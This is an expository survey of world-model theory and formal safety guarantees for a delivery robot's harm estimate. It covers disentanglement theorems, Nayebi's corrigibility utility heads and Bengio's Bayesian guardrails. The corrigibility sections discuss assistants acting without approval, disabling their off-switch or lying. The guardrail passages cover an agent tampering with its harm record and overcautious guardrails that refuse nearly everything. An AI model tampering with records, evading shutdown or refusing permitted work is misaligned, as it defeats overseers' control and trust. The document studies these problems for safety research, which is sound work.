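The impossibility theorem applies to single, unrelated images. A robot's camera records successive frames, which are more informative because most of the scene stays the same from one to the next. The main requirement of the method in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) is pairs of observations that share some factors and differ in others. Nobody has to label which factors changed, or how many.

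Such pairs rule out the mixed model from the two-Gaussian example. If the door speeds up while the lighting stays constant, z₁ changes and z₂ doesn't, but the mixed coordinates u₁ and u₂ both change by the same amount. A model in which only some coordinates change between paired frames therefore cannot use u₁ and u₂ as its coordinates. According to the corresponding theorem in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), every model that meets the assumptions and matches the distribution of pairs must be disentangled, up to the order and scale of its coordinates. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) points out that the number of changed factors can vary from pair to pair.

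Other partial labels can also help. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) work out what three kinds guarantee: labels for only some factors, pairs known to match in a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor. Ranking suits harm because people often find it easier to say which of two situations is more dangerous than to score either one.

The proof for pairs assumes independent factors, but the method seems to tolerate correlation. Träuble and colleagues trained 360 models on pairs that differed in one factor, drawing the changed value in a way that preserved the correlation in the data. Many of these models reached a perfect disentanglement score even at the strongest correlation. Another 1,020 models trained on other kinds of pairs showed the same trend.

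### Using harm labels to pick out features

A harm channel doesn't need every factor in its own coordinate. It would be enough to separate the harm-relevant factors, as a group, from everything else. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, prove that this easier goal is achievable without assuming that the factors are independent or follow any particular distribution. They write about tasks in general, each of which depends on some of the latent variables s. Harm can take the place of a task if engineers have a graded measure of it. Write u for the true function from latents to tasks, û for the learned one, and J for a table of partial derivatives with a row for each task and a column for each latent. The conditions are:

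- The observation is a smooth, reversible function of s, and the learned model reproduces the observations exactly.
- If a task depends on n latents, there are n states at which its rows of J_u are linearly independent.
- The learned table satisfies J_û = J_u M′, where M′ converts between the two sets of latents. For some matrix M with the same pattern of non-zero entries as M′, the row of J_u M at each of those n states has non-zero entries only where the learned row does. This excludes dependencies that vanish because terms happen to cancel.
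- The learned table has no more non-zero entries than the true one.

Under these conditions, the learned latents for a task are a reversible function of only the true latents for that task. Without the last condition, the sparsity requirement, Zheng and colleagues can prove only that the learned model links each task to at least as many latents as the true model does, and any extra ones may be irrelevant.

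To illustrate the second condition, suppose harm depends on the robot's distance d from the door and its speed v. If harm depends only on d − 2v, its derivatives with respect to d and v are always in the ratio 1 to −2, so the rows at any two states are multiples of each other and the condition fails. Engineers then can't tell from the labels whether there are two relevant latents or a single one equal to d − 2v. The harm estimate is no worse, because it needs only that combination, but engineers can't separate distance from speed. If harm instead depends on the time to contact, d/v, the ratio changes from state to state and the condition holds.

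In simulations where a fifth of the latents mattered to the task, the learned task latents captured most of the relevant fifth and little of the rest. On generated pictures of cats, a model with the sparsity penalty could add only a hat or glasses, but without the penalty it also changed the colours.

Nobody knows the true number of links, so engineers have to tune the strength of a penalty. A penalty that is too weak lets irrelevant features into the harm channel, while one that is too strong may remove a real cause of harm, which is more dangerous.

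### Recovering the state up to a rotation

Many recent world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the latent of one observation from the latent of a related one instead of reconstructing images. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses LeJEPA, a JEPA method that trains an encoder to give similar latents to successive observations while keeping the overall distribution of latents Gaussian. The Gaussian constraint prevents the encoder from giving every observation the same latent.

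They assume a world of independent Gaussian factors that drift over time according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how similar successive states are. They prove that every encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. The argument rests on the fact that curved functions of a factor are harder to predict than the factor itself. A linear function of z has correlation ρ with its next value, a purely quadratic one ρ², and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any curvature in the latent raises the loss.

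In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, a linear map from the latent explained more than 99.9 percent of the variance in the true factors. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, among worlds with independent factors, a stable distribution and additive noise, this linear guarantee holds only for the Gaussian.

The guarantee assumes Gaussian motion, but real agents don't move that way. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian process, a linear map from the true angles explained up to 95 percent of the variance in the latent. When the images instead came from recordings of 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards targets, no linear map explained more than half. With pairs of adjacent frames from these recordings, a linear readout explained 71 percent of the variance in the first joint's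 angle and none in the second's. With frames eight apart, the best spacing, it explained 80 and 78 percent. The recordings violated several assumptions at once, including the Gaussian distribution and equal predictability of the joints, so the experiment does not show which violation lowered the explained variance.

A latent that is too small causes a different problem. When the world had eight factors and the latent had fewer coordinates, the encoder kept as many dimensions as it had room for and mostly dropped the rest, instead of storing all eight less accurately. It is an open question which dimensions the encoder keeps. LeJEPA rewards latents that change little between observations, so a factor that changes abruptly, such as the position of a door that is flung open, is a likely candidate to be dropped.

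### Learning what actions would do

Recovering the state is only half of what a harm estimate needs, since it also has to know how each action changes the state. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the analysis to worlds of the form

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action, and all variables are Gaussian. Their guarantee depends on two margins, both of which must be positive.

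The representation margin is λ_min − λ_max², where the λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance of Az + Ba. Each eigenvalue is the share of one direction's next-step variance that the state and action can predict. If the robot's position is 90 percent predictable and the door's movement is 85 percent predictable, the margin is 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04, which is positive, so the guarantee holds. If the door's movement is 50 percent predictable, the margin is −0.31. Some curved function of position might then be easier to predict than the door's movement, and the encoder might represent that function instead. A positive margin is sufficient but not necessary, and in experiments the errors changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero.

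The transition margin measures how much the actions vary once the state is known, along the direction where they vary least. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing in the same state. If the delivery robot's policy brakes whenever a door opens, its recordings contain no case of driving on towards an opening door. A model that predicts a collision would fit those recordings as well as one that predicts open space, and the harm estimate depends on which of them is right.

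A little variation in the agent's actions makes their effects identifiable in principle, but the estimates can still be poor. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any δ, a model can have prediction error δ on the agent's usual actions and an error of δ divided by the transition margin on a broader range of actions. If the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to its usual actions, the margin is 0.01, so the error can be 100 times larger. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a model. In their experiments, though, models trained without any variation predicted the usual actions well and other actions badly, and plans made with them ended far from their goals. More variation nearly eliminated the planning error.

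A working safety filter makes this problem worse because it blocks harmful actions, which keeps them out of the data from which the world model would learn their effects. The definition of the margin also averages over states, which makes no difference in Zhang and colleagues' Gaussian world but could in a real building. If a robot varied its speed freely in empty corridors but never near doors, where the variation matters, its average would still be adequate.

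### From a rotated state to single factors

LeJEPA leaves the same rotational ambiguity as in the two-Gaussian example, and no test of the latent's distribution can remove it. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead use the set of observed variables that each factor affects, which they call the factor's footprint.

If an image is divided into 100 patches, and the door affects 20 of them while the lighting affects all 100, there are 120 links between factors and patches. In the mixed coordinates, u₁ and u₂ each affect all 100 patches, which makes 200 links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that, when the state is known up to a rotation, this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if no two factors affect exactly the same patches and the effects of different factors on a patch do not cancel. One factor may still affect every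 patch that another does, as the lighting does with the door.

DSReg can't separate a warning lamp's hue from its brightness if both affect exactly the same patches. In the experiments, the method recovered nearly every factor when the factors affected different sets of patches, but when two factors affected the same set, it identified them only as a pair.

Whether a harm channel benefits from DSReg depends on how much of the latent it reads. DSReg improved performance on all six tests of modules restricted to a few coordinates, including control, image editing and detecting surprising transitions. It did not change the accuracy of linear readouts that use the whole latent, because a rotation neither adds nor removes information. So DSReg would help an auditor who wants to read a harm rule, or a monitor that watches a single factor, but not a classifier that reads every coordinate. All the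 tests used simulated or rendered scenes.

### Keeping the rule separate

A harm estimate combines features, which describe the state, with a rule, which turns a state and an action into a harm score. The theorems restrict separating the features but not separating the rule.

For instance, suppose the delivery robot's rule is to stop if the door's speed z₁ exceeds 1. With the mixed latent, the equivalent rule is to stop if (u₁ + u₂)/√2 exceeds 1. Both versions make the same decision in every state, and a classifier can learn the second from harm labels without anyone knowing how the factors are mixed. As in a frozen-latent head, the rule can have its own weights, labels and test set, and engineers can shield it from the task's reward, even though its features come from the world model.

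Hand-written rules transfer less easily. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in a rotated latent gives the same plans as planning in the true state, but only for cost functions that a rotation leaves unchanged, such as the distance to a goal. A rotation does change a limit on the speed of one door, so engineers must either learn that limit from labels or first identify the coordinate it refers to.

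A learned rule is also tied to one encoder. If engineers retrain the world model, the new encoder could reverse the sign of u₂ without changing the model's loss. The old rule would then compute (u₁ − u₂)/√2 in terms of the old coordinates, which is z₂, so the robot would stop for bright corridors and ignore doors. The task metrics might not reveal the cause, so engineers need to refit the rule, not just retest it, after each change of encoder.

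If the encoder lacks a feature relevant to harm, training on harm labels can add that feature as well as fit the rule. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested when an extra prediction target adds something to a latent. A feature can't enter the latent unless some training signal can identify it. If reconstruction or memory has already captured the feature, another head adds nothing. A joint head is therefore worth the loss of separation only when the other training signals miss a feature that matters for harm.

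Engineers can test how much information the latent holds about safety before choosing a design. Kim and colleagues fit a linear classifier to the latent, using recordings that the encoder never saw in training. The entropy of the harm label minus the classifier's log loss gives a lower bound on that information. In the opening-door example, a classifier that made full use of the door's state would give a bound of 0.15 bits. Rotating the latent doesn't affect the test, since a linear classifier can undo the rotation. A low result is less conclusive, because a simple classifier may miss information that the latent holds.

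### Where the guarantees fail for rare harms

All of these guarantees concern ideal training on unlimited data, and rare harms strain the assumptions behind each of them.

| Guarantee | What it requires | What goes wrong with a rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Disentangling from pairs | pairs in which the harmful factor changes and others stay the same | the recordings contain few such pairs, or none |
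| Picking out features with harm labels | harm that varies with each relevant factor | measured harm is close to zero, and flat, in almost all the data |
| Recovering the state up to a rotation | Gaussian factors | a factor that is nearly always absent is not Gaussian |
| Learning the effects of actions | varied actions in every state | the agent avoids the harmful actions |
| Recovering single factors with DSReg | a state already known up to a rotation | the earlier failure carries over |

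Even when the assumptions hold approximately, the guarantees limit only the average error, so a recovered factor can still be completely wrong in a rare state. Klindt and colleagues prove that a small excess loss implies a small average squared error in the recovered factors. Suppose that average is 0.01, with each factor scaled to a variance of 1. If a child stands behind the door on one pass in 10,000, the squared error on that pass could be as high as 100 within this average, provided the latent is accurate on all the others.

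Ordinary training also puts little pressure on the encoder to represent such a factor. The entropy of an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is about 0.0015 bits, so an encoder that omits the child loses at most that much information about the child's presence per pass. A sparsity penalty could easily outweigh that loss. Since a frozen-latent head can't recover the feature afterwards, engineers would have to use harm labels to train either the existing encoder, through a joint head, or a separate encoder, and give the rare cases extra weight.

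They would also have to collect those cases deliberately. Klindt and colleagues recommend gathering training data with exploration that resembles a random walk, and Zhang and colleagues' results require varied actions in every state. A robot that works near people can explore that way only in simulation or with dummies, so its harm estimate will also depend on how closely the simulated or staged accidents match real ones.

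## Formal safety arguments that rely on a separate harm judgement

Because training data will always leave gaps in a harm estimate, several theorists have tried to prove an agent safe by controlling how its harm judgement relates to its goals. Their proposals can give the harm judgement separate incentives, meaning that success at the task cannot influence it, or separate knowledge, meaning that it relies on its own observations or its own model of the world.

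### Learning first, acting later

In 2012, Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, took on a circular problem. An AI has to be powerful to learn what people value, but a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned this. Hibbard divides the work between two agents. The first only learns. Given a recorded history h of actions and observations, it returns the program q that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|),

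where |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit must therefore make the history at least four times as probable to be worth including. Because the first agent may not act, many human-level surrogate agents act and talk to people while it observes.

Hibbard proves that this agent will report its best model accurately and do nothing else. Its score depends only on h and q, and h is complete before the agent reports anything, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing the world. It also makes no predictions about what people will do with the report.

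The second agent acts using a utility function defined on the learned model. It evaluates a possible future by having simulated versions of real people rate it from 0 to 1. The ratings come from people as they were when the agent started, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by changing what they want. The designers also fix the list of people at the start, so that the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easier to please.

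This separates incentives by putting the learning before the goals, but the harm judgement still depends on the learned model because the simulated people are part of it. If that model omits the person behind the door, the simulated residents will rate the delivery robot's collision with that person as an uneventful trip. The proof also covers only the first agent. In Hibbard's design, the second agent periodically relearns its model and does predict the effects of its actions, including their effects on the history it will later learn from.

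### A fixed cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that plans with a learned world model but has partly fixed motives. Its cost module produces a single number, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as the agent's level of discomfort. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, for example from damage to the agent or the violation of a built-in constraint. The other part, the critic, is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. Slides from a talk by LeCun (2022) show both parts as functions of the states the world model predicts.

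According to a passage quoted in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the intrinsic cost has to stay fixed to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the behavior of a fixed function can still drift if the latent it reads changes, as with the rule that stopped for bright corridors after retraining. Engineers could freeze the encoder along with the cost, or connect the cost directly to sensors such as a bumper. With a bumper, all the foresight would have to come from the trainable critic.

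Combining the costs into a single number is another weakness. Meta AI's account lists energy use among the intrinsic costs, alongside damage and constraint violations, so the designer still has to decide how much harm to accept to save a given amount of energy. LeCun argues for this design but does not support it with a theorem.

LeCun now works mainly on world models. After leaving Meta, he started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which, according to Smith (2025), aims to build systems that understand physics and have persistent memory. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as its executive chairman. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). An encyclopedia entry, *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, describes it as a research organisation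 that expects to have nothing to sell for about five years.

AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) describes models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. If those details include someone flinging open a door, a cost module that reads only the abstract representation will miss it, whether the module is fixed or trainable.

### Five utility heads

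In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) aims for corrigibility, meaning that people can still correct the agent or shut it down. In the basic version of the problem, the agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the agent off. Five separate functions, called utility heads, score what happens.

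| Head | Score | What it takes to compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | the assistant's own move |
| U₂, switch access | minus the expected change in whether the off-switch works | beliefs about the state before and after the move |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | the true state |
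| U₄, low impact | minus the average expected change in a set of auxiliary goals | beliefs about the state before and after the move |
| U₅, task | usefulness, between −B and B | the true state and the action's effects |

A lexicographic ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Nayebi approximates one with a weighted sum, w₁U₁ + … + w₅U₅, in which the weights decrease from w₁ to w₅ and satisfy three further conditions:

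- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + Bw₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + Bw₅
- w₄ > 2Bw₅/c

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the smallest impact penalty the guarantee must cover. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 50, 40, 30, 25 and 1 meet all the conditions.

Suppose the delivery robot can drive on without approval, arriving on time with an impact penalty of 0.1. If it tells no lies and leaves the switch alone, it scores −50 + 30 − 2.5 + 1 = −21.5. Waiting scores 50 + 30 − 1 = 79 even if the delivery fails completely. The margin is much smaller between two approved routes. A punctual route with an impact penalty of 0.1 contributes −2.5 + 1 = −1.5, while a late route with no impact contributes −1, so the late route scores half a point higher. If the low-impact head estimated the penalty as 0.07 instead of 0.1, the punctual route would score higher.

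### What the theorems require of each head

Nayebi begins by proving that no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent corrigible in all environments with an off-switch, an action that replaces the reward with a larger constant, and catastrophic states that the reward mistakenly favours. Nayebi also combines the five heads into one weighted sum, so the guarantee has to come from what the heads measure and how far apart their weights are.

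The first theorem covers a single round with perfect heads. In that setting, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimises its impact, and only then pursues the task.

The second theorem allows for errors. Let e be the largest error in the weighted sum over all possible histories, and let s be the planner's shortfall from the best achievable expected score. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a penalised impact is at most

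(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(s + 4e).

The Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. In the robot example they are 13, 33 and 0.5, so the first factor is 2.1, almost all of it from the 0.5 margin between impact and task. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1 percent with a perfect planner requires e to be below 0.0012, on a score that can range from −146 to 81.

An error in one head counts in proportion to its weight. If the low-impact head were the only source of error, the largest tolerable error would be about 0.00005. The deference head has a stricter limit because its weight is larger, but it only has to recognise the assistant's own move. Truthfulness and impact are harder because judging them requires knowledge of the world.

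The paper's abstract describes the heads' errors as mean squared errors, but the theorems limit the largest error. Heads with a small average error could still miss a rare hazard, such as the child behind the door.

The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to copies that the agent creates, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅ and γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. Δ₃ is less than c × w₄, and the conditions on the weights make M larger than 4.5w₄. Together these require

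γ < c/(9 + c),

which is 0.1 at best and 0.011 for c = 0.1. An agent that discounts the next step by 90 percent or more can hardly plan. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but M grows with the weights, so this cannot satisfy the condition.

Even a head with no learning error can miss harm. U₂ and U₄ compare the assistant's beliefs before and after a move. If those beliefs leave out the person behind the door, the head correctly computes an expected impact of zero. Nayebi suggests measuring U₄ as a distance in a language model's latent space, but it would then miss whatever the model misses. U₄ also penalises any change to the auxiliary goals, including improvements, and ignores injuries that don't affect them.

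The human overseer therefore has to make most of the harm judgement. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still do more harm than good, and rules this out by assuming that the overseer always switches the assistant off when the action looks worse than stopping, given what the overseer can see. The overseer may see things that the assistant doesn't, so this design can separate knowledge as well as incentives. But if neither can see behind the door, the overseer will approve the collision.

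### Harm as an event inside each theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many candidate world models, called theories. Each theory τ predicts the observations and assigns a probability of harm, h(τ), to a proposed action. Harm can have any yes-or-no definition, including one based on counterfactuals. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability p(τ), proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the data. A guardrail must limit the probability of harm under the true theory, τ*, even though τ* is unknown.

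When the observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. By definition,

p(τ*) h(τ*) ≤ p(τ′) h(τ′).

After enough data, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior, so the chosen theory τ′ satisfies p(τ′) ≤ p(τ*). It follows that h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′), so the chosen theory never understates the harm. The proof does not specify how much data is enough.

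An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so Bengio and colleagues prove a second bound that doesn't assume independent observations. They show that 1/p(τ*), where p(τ*) is the posterior probability of the true theory, never rises on average as data arrive. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

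The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. That combined posterior is at most 1, so every theory with a posterior of at least κ stays. Therefore, if κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior, that theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step. When it does, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns is at least as high as the true harm probability.

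The delivery robot might have three theories about the next few seconds:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm if the robot drives on |
|---|---|---|
| The door will stay shut | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The door opens on a tenth of passes | 0.08 | 0.059 |
| Someone is about to come out | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Averaging over the theories gives a harm probability of 0.024. With κ = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and uses 0.059. With κ = 0.01, it keeps all three and uses 0.50. A robot that stops when the harm probability is above 0.1 would stop only with the guardrail at κ = 0.01.

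The right κ depends on the prior of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is 0.2, any κ below 0.01 gives 95 percent confidence. If it is one in a million, κ has to be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail will have to account for many far-fetched theories. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit the resulting overcaution as an open problem.

### Testing the cautious bound

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game with ten actions. Each action had ten known on/off features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to its average reward. The agent updated its beliefs about the 1,024 possible lists after each reward and favoured actions with high expected rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards also raised the risk of an explosion.

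They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting. A guardrail that knew the true list almost eliminated deaths when its limit on harm probability was low enough. At a limit of 0.1 per action it allowed many deaths, because a 10 percent risk taken 25 times gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged over the theories had no deaths at strict limits and frequent deaths at looser ones. The cautious guardrail rejected almost everything when κ was near 0 and very little when κ was near 1. At intermediate values it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

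The bound held more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm when κ was large. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless κ is below about 0.001, where the guardrail is most conservative.

The game also favoured the method because the true theory was always among the candidates, so it didn't test what happens when every candidate is wrong.

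Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the record will show harm. The two fit the data equally well as long as the recording works, so more data cannot show that the first is right. If κ is small enough, both stay in the set. The guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt to tamper, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm. After a successful attempt, the false record would count as evidence for the wrong theory.

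### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a research organisation, is working on a system called the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single predictor that supplies both the world knowledge and the harm probabilities. It estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed data set and a prior. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the manager said that the corridor was empty" is a different kind of evidence from a sensor reading. A guardrail outside the predictor contains the definition of harm and determines what to release.

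The main safeguard is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that happens because of a deployed prediction may reward, penalise or select the predictor during that training run. Suppose a building publishes the predictor's forecasts of corridor traffic, and residents stay in when it forecasts a crowd. Without this rule, engineers could keep whichever version of the predictor was most accurate after publication, which could select for forecasts that change people's behaviour. Engineers can add observed consequences to a later data set, but only as ordinary records for training a new predictor.

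The formal definition uses a relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, so it cannot favour one future over an equally probable one. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that training involves asking what would happen if the predictor gave a particular answer, and that ensuring accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

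Before the system releases a prediction, the guardrail compares the probability of harm H with and without the release:

increase = max{0, logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)},

where Q is the predictor and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). It withholds the prediction if the increase is at least α. With α = 1, it would block a release that raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 1 percent, an increase of 2.3. It would allow one that raises it from 20 to 40 percent, an increase of 0.98. A designer who cares about the number of people hurt would need a much smaller α or an additional limit on the absolute risk.

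The comparison also holds only if withholding is safe. An agent would need a safe default action instead, and a self-driving car on a motorway may not have one.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Many releases that each pass the α test could together cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment, A_safe, and call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than that. Their main theorem is

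P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction of any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof only sums over the bands, so the guarantee depends on showing that R and C are small.

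For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if a guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration's result depends entirely on it. If one missing feature causes the predictor to misjudge all such messages, a predictor that makes one error will make nearly all of them, and the fraction could be close to 1 percent even without a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be common if harmful errors barely affect the loss, which is true of errors about rare harms. As a partial remedy, they require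 training to give enough weight to questions about harm. These questions would then help determine what the shared predictor learns, as they do in a joint head.

The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Such training gives no signal about consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for example if they fit the data in a way that is easy for the optimiser to find. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

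A weaker result does not need the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes safe if a guardrail using that posterior would be safe. This result provides no guarantee for predictors partway through training.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from the guarantee:

- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation
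- deliberate misuse, malicious queries and manipulated training data
- agents built around the predictor, and several predictors interacting
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognise

The last exclusion matters most in the case of the person behind the door. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so if the data never revealed the hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly would count as safe even if the robot drove into someone.

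### Whether the guarantee assumes what it should prove

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that relying on the 2024 bound is circular. The bound requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a positive prior. To check this, engineers would have to verify that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm. If they could do that, they would already have solved most of the problem the bound was supposed to solve. The essay also says that if the condition fails, no guarantee remains, even an approximate one.

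This objection is more practical than logical, because it is easier to include the true theory among the candidates than to know which candidate is true. The 2026 paper replies along these lines that its theories can be programs of any length, and that every known scientific model can be written as a program. If the world is computable, a broad enough set will include a correct theory, and nobody has to identify it in advance.

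The reply makes the condition more plausible but weakens the bound. In a set of programs that broad, a long, detailed true theory has a tiny prior. The 2024 guardrail would then need an equally tiny κ, and would refuse almost everything. No real system could search through all those programs, so engineers would have to approximate, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors.

The essay is slightly too harsh in saying that nothing remains. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. But they measure closeness by how well a theory predicts all the observations, so the closest candidate may still leave out a rare victim whom the guardrail is meant to protect.

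The essay raises a similar objection to the claim that the Scientist AI has no goals, since anyone could build an agent around it. The 2026 paper also says that the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. It requires explicit, audited rules for the surrounding software, but a theorem about training cannot show whether people will follow those rules, which is a matter of governance.

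### Which proposals separate knowledge

All five proposals try to protect the harm judgement from the agent's incentives, but in most of them the judgement still depends on the same knowledge as the agent's other predictions.

| Proposal | How it separates incentives | Where knowledge about harm comes from | What the safety argument depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | learning ends before acting begins | the learned model | a model that represents people and their values correctly |
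| LeCun | a fixed intrinsic cost | states predicted by the world model | a latent that keeps its meaning |
| Nayebi | separate heads with widely spaced weights | the agent's beliefs and the overseer's observations | tiny worst-case errors and a vigilant overseer |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | a guardrail that ignores reward | a set of candidate theories | a true theory with a large enough prior |
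| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | training without feedback from consequences | the shared predictor | rare dangerous predictors and a posterior that recognises the hazards |

Only Nayebi's overseer can contribute observations that the agent lacks. Sharing knowledge avoids the information loss of a bumper-only harm channel, but the harm judgement then has the same gaps as the world model.

At least one of the proofs is compatible with giving the guardrail knowledge separate from the planner's. The 2024 bound requires the guardrail's theories to include the true one, but the planner doesn't have to use the same theories. Engineers could give the guardrail its own sensors and theories, and the bound would still hold under the same assumptions. They would have to train two models of the same dynamics, though, and the proof doesn't establish whether those models would make different mistakes.

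## Experiments on whether separate modules specialise

Two separately trained networks may learn overlapping functions, because separating them doesn't by itself determine what each one learns. A module's specialisation is the degree to which it performs a function that other modules don't. Researchers have measured it on arithmetic, handwritten digits and video games, where the intended division of labour is easier to define than in a robot. None of these experiments used harm labels, so their results apply to harm modules only where the training is similar.

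### When training has to assign the jobs

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether modules find their own specialities. In the simplest version, a network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a code c for the rule that applies. The correct answer is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂, so each rule is a different weighted sum. There were between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular network had one module per rule. They compared four models:

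- The monolithic model is one large network.
- In the modular model, every module gives an answer and a confidence, and the output is the confidence-weighted sum.
- The modular-op model sets those weights from the rule code alone, so the two numbers cannot distract it.
- In the ground-truth modular model, the experimenters assign one module to each rule.

They trained about 20,000 models, including recurrent and attention-based versions, and measured collapse, where some modules go unused, and poor specialisation. The worst-case measure of collapse is 1 − R × min p(m), where R is the number of rules and p(m) is module m's average share of the work. One measure of poor specialisation is 1 − I(module; rule)/log R, which is zero when each module handles exactly one rule. For example, suppose there are four equally common rules, and two modules take one rule each, a third takes two and the fourth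 takes none. Worst-case collapse is then 1, the maximum. Knowing which module is in use gives 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so the specialisation measure is 0.25.

The ground-truth model usually performed best. The ordinary modular model generally beat the monolithic one, but often by only a small margin. When there were few rules, the monolithic model did about as well or better. Both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the rule code alone improved specialisation only slightly. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, so tuning might close some of the gap.

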